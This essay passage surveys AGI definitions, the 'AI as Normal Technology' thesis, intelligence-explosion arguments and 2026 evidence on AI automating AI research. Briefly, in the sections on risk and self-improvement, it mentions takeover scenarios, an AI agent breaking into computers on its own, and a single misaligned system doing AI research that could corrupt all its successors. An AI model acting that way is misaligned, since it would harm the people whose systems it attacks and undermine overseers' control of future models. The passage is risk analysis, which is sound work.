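Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen some cases and must now predict yes or no for three new ones. If all eight combinations of answers are equally likely, an average of 1.5 predictions will be right, whether they come from a child, an LLM or a coin toss.

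The no free lunch theorem rules out a system that is best at every conceivable problem. A system could still match people at the tasks people face without contradicting the theorem, because those tasks are a small and highly structured subset of all problems. The human brain is subject to the same theorem and handles those tasks well enough.

A more practical version of the argument is that a system with limited resources does better if it spends them on one task. AlphaFold became very good at predicting the shapes of proteins because Google DeepMind built it for that purpose, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could predict them as well. This may be true of the very best performance on a single task. But they accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, and that a broad model may contain specialized parts. A single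 product that used different parts for proteins and laundry would therefore fit their theory, and most people would call it general.

### Ten abilities and an overall score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, tried to make the human standard precise in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological account of human mental abilities, and gave each a maximum of 10 points.

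| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but three of the ten abilities did not improve and one stayed at zero. GPT-5 could not remember something it had learned a few days earlier unless someone put it back into the prompt. Adding the scores with equal weights hides such gaps, whereas multiplying them would give GPT-5 a zero. A system with full marks in nine abilities but no ability to form new memories would score 90%, although a person with the same deficit would struggle to hold almost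 any job.

The definition also does not require a system to act independently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition does not specify whether answering prompts is enough, and that it is broad because it covers many abilities, without requiring success in new conditions. A system could therefore reach 100% without ever carrying out a project by itself.

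Economic definitions emphasize independence. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to what employers and governments care about, but the standard changes over time. If machines take over a task and it becomes cheap, paid human work shifts towards whatever machines do badly.

### The exchange in *Nature*

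In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argue that it does. They cite a Turing test in which people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans, along with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with new proofs. Their commentary assumes that people have general intelligence and sets aside LeCun's contrary view as too remote from the usual debate. They do not think an AI has to excel at everything, since human intelligence comes in degrees. They accuse skeptics who retreat to a new objection each time AI succeeds of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

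Marcus and two colleagues replied in *Nature*. In the longer version of the reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a right answer reveals little about how a system reached it. In one experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but few psychologists would credit them with flexible reasoning. When LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdict using different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people became more cautious but the models stayed confident.

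This is a useful warning, because a system that reasons differently may also fail differently. But the difference will eventually show up in behaviour, and researchers can test for it. If the hidden process mattered even when it never affected the results, no evidence could settle the question, and the answer would be irrelevant to whether the system was dangerous.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that LLMs lacked persistent goals, struggled with long tasks and depended on people to set up and correct their work. The claim about long tasks was soon outdated, as METR later estimated that the best models could finish some tasks that take a person about a week. The claim about dependence on people has held up better, because the same models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations.

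### One system and several verdicts

The argument returned in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. Both run companies that profit from the claim, but the larger difficulty is that the answer depends on the definition:

| Standard | How Astra compares |
|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Doubtful: 41.4% on AutomationBench, and much valuable work is physical |
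| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The 2025 scores stop at GPT-5 |
| Efficient learning of new tasks (Chollet) | Strong on unfamiliar games, at a high cost per game |
| Adapting to exceed people at any task (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Not met |
| Broad competence of a human kind (Chen and colleagues) | Met, since they thought earlier models had it |
| Reliable, self-directed competence in new situations (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | Not met, according to Marcus |

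People's standards have also changed. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini program, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years ago, according to The Decoder. He now thinks they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. The first of these is close to the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. Someone could say this changes the standard to exclude models that would have met it, but it may also be an honest discovery that the original idea of AGI combined abilities that can exist separately.

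### Whether the risk argument needs AGI

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on AGI, since an APS system can be poor at many things. Goldfeder and colleagues also write, for a different purpose, that AI does not have to be general to be "groundbreaking and powerful". If LeCun is right that specialized systems outperform general ones, the first dangerous system may well be specialized.

The impossibility arguments also cover less than they appear to. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns programs that behave like people, so even a sound version would not apply to a system that planned well but entirely unlike people do. Landgrebe and Smith's claim is more relevant because a system that could not cope with an open, changing world would make a poor strategist. Still, they call LLMs very effective at software engineering when people carefully review the output, and an attack on a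 computer network takes place in a far more regular setting than everyday life.

An AI's particular weaknesses matter more than whether it is called generally intelligent. An agent that forgot everything it learned would struggle to pursue a plan for months, though it might get around this by writing notes to itself, as Astra did when it played the ARC-AGI-3 games.

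## The view of AI as a normal technology with slow effects

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that models could keep improving quickly while the effects on the economy take decades to arrive. Their skepticism does not depend on a limit to what AI can do. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread as slowly and unevenly as earlier technologies did. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

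Their view therefore does not depend on whether Marcus or LeCun is right about language models. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new supporters who might have misunderstood the thesis. They said that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against it.

### Four stages between a model and its effects

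A new language model changes very little by itself. Somebody has to build a product with it, people have to start using the product, and organizations have to change how they work. Narayanan lists a measure and some speed limits for each stage in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
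| Products | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much the tool helps | Models can do a task but not reliably |
| Adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

People easily underestimate the gap between a model and a product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

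Progress at the early stages also depends on the later ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close analysis of the 2025 essay, compares chess programs with self-driving cars. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero needed three hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. A chess program can safely play a huge number of games overnight, but a car company has to put a few cars on real roads, see what goes wrong and then build a better version. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much valuable work to resemble driving, partly because companies keep some of their knowledge secret and never write down much of the rest.

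### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan illustrates the last stage with the electrification of factories. The economist Paul David used the same history in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", written when computers were spreading but had not yet done much for measured productivity. The dynamo, an electric generator, dates from the 1870s. American factories took nearly half a century to reorganize to take full advantage of it, according to DeLong's account of David's work in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*.

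The delay is easier to understand if one follows a single factory through the stages:

1. Engineers invent the dynamo and the electric motor.
2. Manufacturers turn the motor into a product that can drive heavy machinery.
3. The factory's owner replaces the steam engine with one large motor. It turns the same central shaft as before, and the machines still stand in a line along that shaft. The owner may save some fuel, but the work itself hasn't changed.
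4. The owner gives each machine its own small motor. The machines no longer have to stand along a shaft, so the owner can arrange them in the order in which the work flows.

Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains that the last step in electrifying factories required owners to redesign the entire factory and all of its equipment. A better motor would not have helped much, because an owner with a motor twice as powerful would still have had a central shaft and would still have needed money, new machines and workers who knew the new layout.

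Electrification is only one precedent, however. The economist Paul Krugman considers it a good choice but wants to give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without any radical new technology, and the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, add the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one.

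AI also spreads under easier conditions than the electric motor did. A developer can offer a new model overnight to hundreds of millions of people who already own the necessary computers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and admit that they were wrong to dismiss the feeling of unusual speed as a cognitive bias. But they see access as only one of many steps in diffusion, and they think easier access has made the whole process only slightly faster.

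### Why a faster model need not mean faster change

Suppose a lawsuit takes ten weeks, and the lawyers spend two of them drafting documents and the other eight waiting for the court, the client and the other side. If AI makes the drafting ten times as fast, the lawsuit takes 8.2 weeks, and if AI makes it instantaneous, eight. No improvement in the model can save more than 20% of the time unless somebody also changes the other eight weeks.

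Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find that earlier software has already sped up many of the tks AI is good at, while regulation and other outside constraints hold back the rest. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are plain. In law and scientific research, competition can also cancel out the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

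Narayanan's best example is radiology. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, radiologists' employment and wages were still rising, according to Thompson (2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). Narayanan suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks, so automating the tasks one by one does not replace the person. He does not claim that radiologists have a specific skill that AI lacks.

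In all of these examples, the organization around the AI stays roughly as it is. Second Thoughts suggests that new companies, or countries with few rules, could build their work around AI from the start and drive slower competitors out of business. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety concerns will and should still limit the pace of adoption. Their reply is more convincing for hospitals than for software or advertising, where mistakes do less harm and fewer rules apply.

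### Jordan on economics and science fiction

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, has long argued that people should study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. In 2019 he published an article subtitled "The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" and warned that the term "artificial intelligence" would mislead people. On 4 October 2026 the newspaper *Libération* published an interview with him, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). He declined to call superintelligence absurd but said it was "a science-fiction term" and did harm when it dominated public debate.

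Jordan directed his criticism at Hinton in particular. In Jordan's account, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. Engineers could then make any number of copies and combine what they all learned, which would produce exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan said that no step of this was credible, but he did not address the steps individually. The copying step is plausible, since companies already run many copies of each model. It is less clear whether the copies can learn from their work and share the results.

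Jordan thinks companies want to use AI but would rather run it themselves than pay OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, now let them do so. In his view, the American laboratories could then collapse without bringing down the economy. He also doubts that a personal assistant for shopping and calendars would justify what AI developers are spending. These arguments are about who will profit from AI. They give little support to the idea that its effects will be slow, because cheap models that companies can run themselves would make adoption easier.

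### Whether models learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, both argued in 2025 that models do not learn on the job, which might make them less useful to companies than their test scores suggest. A new employee is often of little use at first and becomes valuable by remembering corrections, noticing what customers want and practising. An LLM normally stops changing when its training ends, so it starts each new task with the same abilities, plus whatever notes someone has put into its prompt. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil written notes about what went wrong.

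The systems of 2026 have weakened this argument without refuting it. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games as it played them, but Forrester noted that "the learning dies with the run". Today's models also do not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up the shared understanding that a colleague would. Models can use notes to carry facts from one session to the next fairly well, but notes are a poor substitute for practice when a skill is hard to put into words.

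Longer runs may make it less important for AI agents to remember what they learn from one project to the next. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept, in a set of newsletter posts, that there is mounting evidence of agents working on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. If an agent can work on one project for weeks, it can use what it learned on the first day for the rest of the project, even if it forgets everything afterwards.

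Models' inability to learn on the job is a reason to expect AI's effects to be delayed, but the delay could end suddenly. Patel thought that if developers solved this problem, copies of a model in thousands of different jobs could pool what they had learned, and the system might become superintelligent quite quickly. This is close to the argument by Hinton that Jordan dismissed.

### What the adoption figures measure

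Supporters and critics of the normal-technology view often quote figures for different stages. One survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, for an estimated productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The two ranges imply that AI raised output by about a quarter during the hours of use. If use grew to 20% of working hours and the benefit per hour stayed the same, productivity would rise by about 5%. Over ten years, that would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, a valuable but not revolutionary gain.

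The share of people using AI has continued to grow. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* put self-reported use in the United States at 62% in May 2026. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute such comparisons. Only 20% of Americans had adopted personal computers within three years of the first mass-market models, but computers were expensive and their owners might use them for hours a day, whereas someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as an AI user.

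One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples partly weakens their argument. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users were choosing one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to switch reasoning on automatically, and use increased sharply. They treat this as a success for product design, which fits their second stage. But it also shows that a single update can end a habit that looked like a lasting limit on adoption.

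Programming is a better test, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared body of code, doubled at one firm. Pull requests measure how much work programmers submitted, not how useful it was. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity far more than it had raised software releases or downloads. We would expect this result from the lawsuit example. Writing code became much faster, but someone still had to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

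Revenue growth, by contrast, suggests that demand for AI is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualized revenue of the major AI companies grew more than tenfold in about two years. Customers have to pay for what they use, so this is better evidence of demand than a survey answer. But what customers spend on AI does not show how much more they produce with it. Nvidia's fast-growing revenue is even less direct evidence, since it measures how much companies are investing in computing power for the future.

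The wider economy showed little sign of transformation by May 2026. Thompson reported average growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and unemployment below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. He also quoted Chollet, who said there was "still zero job from 2022" that AI could do from start to finish. This evidence fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, but it also fits the main rival view, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published the same month as the original essay. In that scenario, AI researchers automate their own work first and superintelligence emerges inside a laboratory, so the economy could look ordinary until shortly before it changed.

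### Work that need not wait for ordinary firms

Critics of the slow view argue that AI could skip several of the stages in some kinds of work. An AI that worked remotely could use the same email, documents and programs as a human contractor, so a company could give it a job without redesigning the office. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt to the work, whereas people had to adapt their work to earlier technologies. This depends on how well AI can learn the unwritten habits of a workplace, an ability that Patel and Karpathy found missing.

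AI research is a stronger case for fast effects. A laboratory invents the model, builds the tools and employs the first users, so it doesn't need an outside customer's permission to use the model in its own research. Much of the work is programming, where tests give an agent quick feedback without field trials. Some people also think a system trained to a superhuman level at programming would gain general skills that carry over to other fields. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI improving itself in this way by 2028 at 60%.

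Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. A better model would still need data from hospitals, approval from regulators and customers willing to change. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) summarizes a similar argument from the investment firm Citadel Securities, that a technology's ability to improve itself does not make people adopt it any faster. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that researchers were nowhere near self-improving AI. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if researchers achieved self-improvement.

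Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is good on economic growth, because an AI in a laboratory cannot treat patients or build houses without a lot of outside cooperation. It is much weaker on takeover. They acknowledged in May 2026 that attackers can do damage with AI without waiting for organizations to adopt it. They meant human attackers, but the same is true of an AI agent that breaks into computers on its own. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI to be widely used either, only that some sufficiently capable systems are deployed.

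Narayanan and Kapoor separate their economics from their case for safety. The case for safety depends on whether people can control AI and make society more resilient, and they say that a reader can accept the economics without it, as Thompson does. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, objects to deriving one conclusion from the other. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

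### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Such predictions are hard to make because they do not count new capabilities as evidence against their thesis, which they describe as a claim so weak that many readers find it almost tautological. They said that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

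Evidence against this view would have to come from the later stages, when AI is built into products and adopted. A large rise in productivity across many industries within a few years would be strong evidence, especially if firms had not first spent years reorganizing. Another sign would be an AI trained entirely in the laboratory for work such as treating patients or managing a business that then did the work reliably without the long field trials that self-driving cars needed. "AI as Normal Technology" also offers a narrower test. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, on the grounds that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee.

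A slow year for the economy is evidence for one side over the other only if AI research is already largely automated. If laboratories automated most of their research and the rest of the world kept changing at its usual pace for several years, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would have passed its hardest test.

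## Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change would be least likely to hold if AI took over the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate.

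His conclusion needs one more premise, that the gains do not shrink too fast. If the first machine's successor gains 10 points on some scale, the next gains 5, and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points, even though every machine designs a better one.

Carlsmith's argument does not require an intelligence explosion, but one would make his later premises more likely. If AI improved enormously within months, people would have little time to react to early incidents. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that a single misaligned system doing AI research could corrupt all its successors.

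### Chollet's 2017 essay and the replies

Chollet disputed Good's argument in an essay first called "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reproduces the essay's opening. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak discussed it on his blog.

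Chollet argued that intelligence is always specific to a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up without human company never learn to speak. He also cited the no-free-lunch theorem, as LeCun and his co-authors later did. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a coin of unknown bias. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of another head after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about 67%. Someone who always guesses 73% will do slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule will do well on coins with any bias. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails alternated. Some learners are therefore more general than others in any world with regular patterns. An AI would need some experience of a new situation, but Chollet did not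 show that it would need a lot.

Chollet also thought that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. The most intelligent people alive are not exceptionally powerful to the same degree, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all very similar, so comparing people reveals little about a mind with far more hardware. He argued that studying the smartest chimpanzee would not have justified concluding that humans would never reach the Moon. He then imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have only computers to work with, and suggested that progress might be only 50 times faster because they would have to wait for experiments. That would still be a dramatic change, but Yudkowsky thereby conceded much of Chollet's point about surroundings.

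Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence on history. But he thought that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate scientific discovery. This is a better argument for rapid progress than Good's because it does not depend on a lone genius.

Chollet also argued that no human has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Billions of people built up the necessary knowledge over thousands of years, and he expected a superhuman AI to be no better than a person at designing something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. But AI researchers cannot always test ideas as cheaply as a program can practise a game, because they often need expensive training runs.

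A company could also run a great many copies of an AI, which together might do the work that Chollet attributes to civilization. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam doubts that this would be enough. He finds that adding agents speeds up work on many problems, but that the benefit shrinks very quickly on harder ones as more agents join. He acknowledges that there is still little experimental data.

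Finally, Chollet argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools, yet it advances at a roughly constant pace. He claimed that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, because new bottlenecks keep appearing, such as longer training for researchers and the difficulty of coordinating them. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies, and he cited the exponential growth of the world economy as a counterexample to the general claim. Barak thought that scientific progress had in fact accelerated.

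They disagree partly because they use different measures. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the number of transistors grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly. The amount of research needed for each doubling is a more informative measure.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry kept up a steady pace only by hiring more and more researchers.

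The philosopher David Thorstad uses such evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that it is an extraordinary claim that AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people, and that it rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. His reasons are that ideas become harder to find, one slow part of the process can hold back the rest, and hardware runs into physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether gains look linear also depends on the scale, because each fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor.

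Thorstad is right that Good's conclusion does not follow automatically, but the chip figures weaken Good's argument less than they seem to. Over about four decades, density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. If chips could have done the research themselves, and better chips had meant proportionally more research, effort would have grown much faster than those doublings required. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are strong enough.

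### The growth model

Economists make this precise with a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how efficiently it uses computing power, and let *R* be the research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As long as people do the research, *A* can grow steadily only if *R* keeps rising.

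Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. With suitable units, *R* = *A*, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β).

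The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months. The values of λ and β are invented.

| λ | β | λ/β | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 9.7 months | 5.2 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 78 months | 30 years |

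Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In the top row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 months. This cannot happen in reality, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such a result as a sign of where the model stops applying. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each feedback cycle takes shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a new system always took at least a month, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would not approach infinity at any fixed date.

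The model also describes an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence, in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but their ability stays the same. The paper regards this as roughly a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. However, the model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency and capability separately, so that better technology both makes AI labour cheaper and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, cheap AI labour is of limited use while people still have to do some of them.

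### What limits on computing power change

An AI that does AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as to run itself. By one estimate, only 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments.

Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and on experimental computing power *E*, so that *R* = *A*^0.5 × *E*^0.5. If *E* stays fixed, doubling *A* raises research effort by only 41%, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(0.5λ − β). Progress then accelerates only if λ/β is above 2. In the table's case with a ratio of 1.6, progress would slow down instead of exploding.

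It is unclear how far labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour and computing power are good substitutes. In the second, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, each is almost useless without the other, so more AI researchers would add almost nothing once the available computers were busy.

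Even with enough computers, the gains from improving one part of an AI system can soon run out, just as faster drafting could shorten the ten-week lawsuit only so far. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one, the total computing power needed can never fall below half the original amount. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call such short-lived progress a growth spurt. The calculation is a mathematical version of Chollet's argument about bottlenecks.

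The same paper describes a way around a shortage of computing power. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more computers. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because somebody has to build chips, data centres and power supplies.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from past growth. When software improves at a steady rate, the effect of more research offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of *A* divided by that of *R*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that *A* and *R* have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, on the borderline.

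The ratio of growth in software efficiency to growth in research effort is very uncertain. Estimates of software progress include 2.5-fold a year for training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, the ratio is ln 2.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.8 with the lower figure and ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 with the higher one. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

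A ratio above 1 would be enough only if AI did all the research, which it does not. For the present situation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- the ratio λ/β, which they put at 1;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%, which they put at 6.5.

The product must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measure capability so that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, counts as a 100% rise on a logarithmic scale. By their figures, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

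One estimate of how close the industry is to the threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The staff probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be even lower.

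This conclusion depends heavily on the ratio. If λ/β were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. At 0.8, the threshold would rise to about 19%. In a METR (2026) note, two of the economists described their figures as "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. They also expect the gain per point to rise as AI takes on more research. Their paper is therefore good evidence that a self-sustaining process had not begun, but it is a poor guide to how soon one might begin.

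Naam is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculates that the feedback loop would have to strengthen roughly five- to tenfold to sustain itself, compared with less than twofold on Cunningham and colleagues' central figures. He argues, among other reasons, that AI can automate only short stretches of research and that each advance needs much more money and computing power than the last. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

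### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying code snippets from chatbots to using agents that write whole files. Anthropic reported that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

An eightfold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research. METR (2026) estimated the effect for a researcher who used to spend half of the day coding. In a standard economic model, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may well be false.

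Marcus dismissed Anthropic's warnings in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* in June 2026. He wrote that the company had shown "just faster coding" under human control, and that AGI would require new ideas.

In September Anthropic published an index of who does its research. By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

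The same month, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also relied on OpenAI's own measurement, and people still chose the research priorities. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from the company's report showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers evidently found the tools useful, but their spending does not measure how much they discovered.

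Independent tests of AI working alone gave weaker results. METR used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model fastest. Over 82 steps, the contestants had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that one further percentage point required about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models the same task with a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the models made only small contributions. They started from a highly optimized version, so most of the easy improvements were gone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick the apples on the lower branches.

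Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about what AI could achieve by working on the easier research problems. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI progressed very quickly by working with great persistence on many problems within its reach. The comparison works well for research that an AI can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. It is less convincing for new ways of training a large model, because testing them can take months of experiments, while a computer can check a proof without any.

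### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' worth of progress in one year.

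METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR gave a wider range, 1.3 to 3 times, for the overall speed-up on well-defined tasks.

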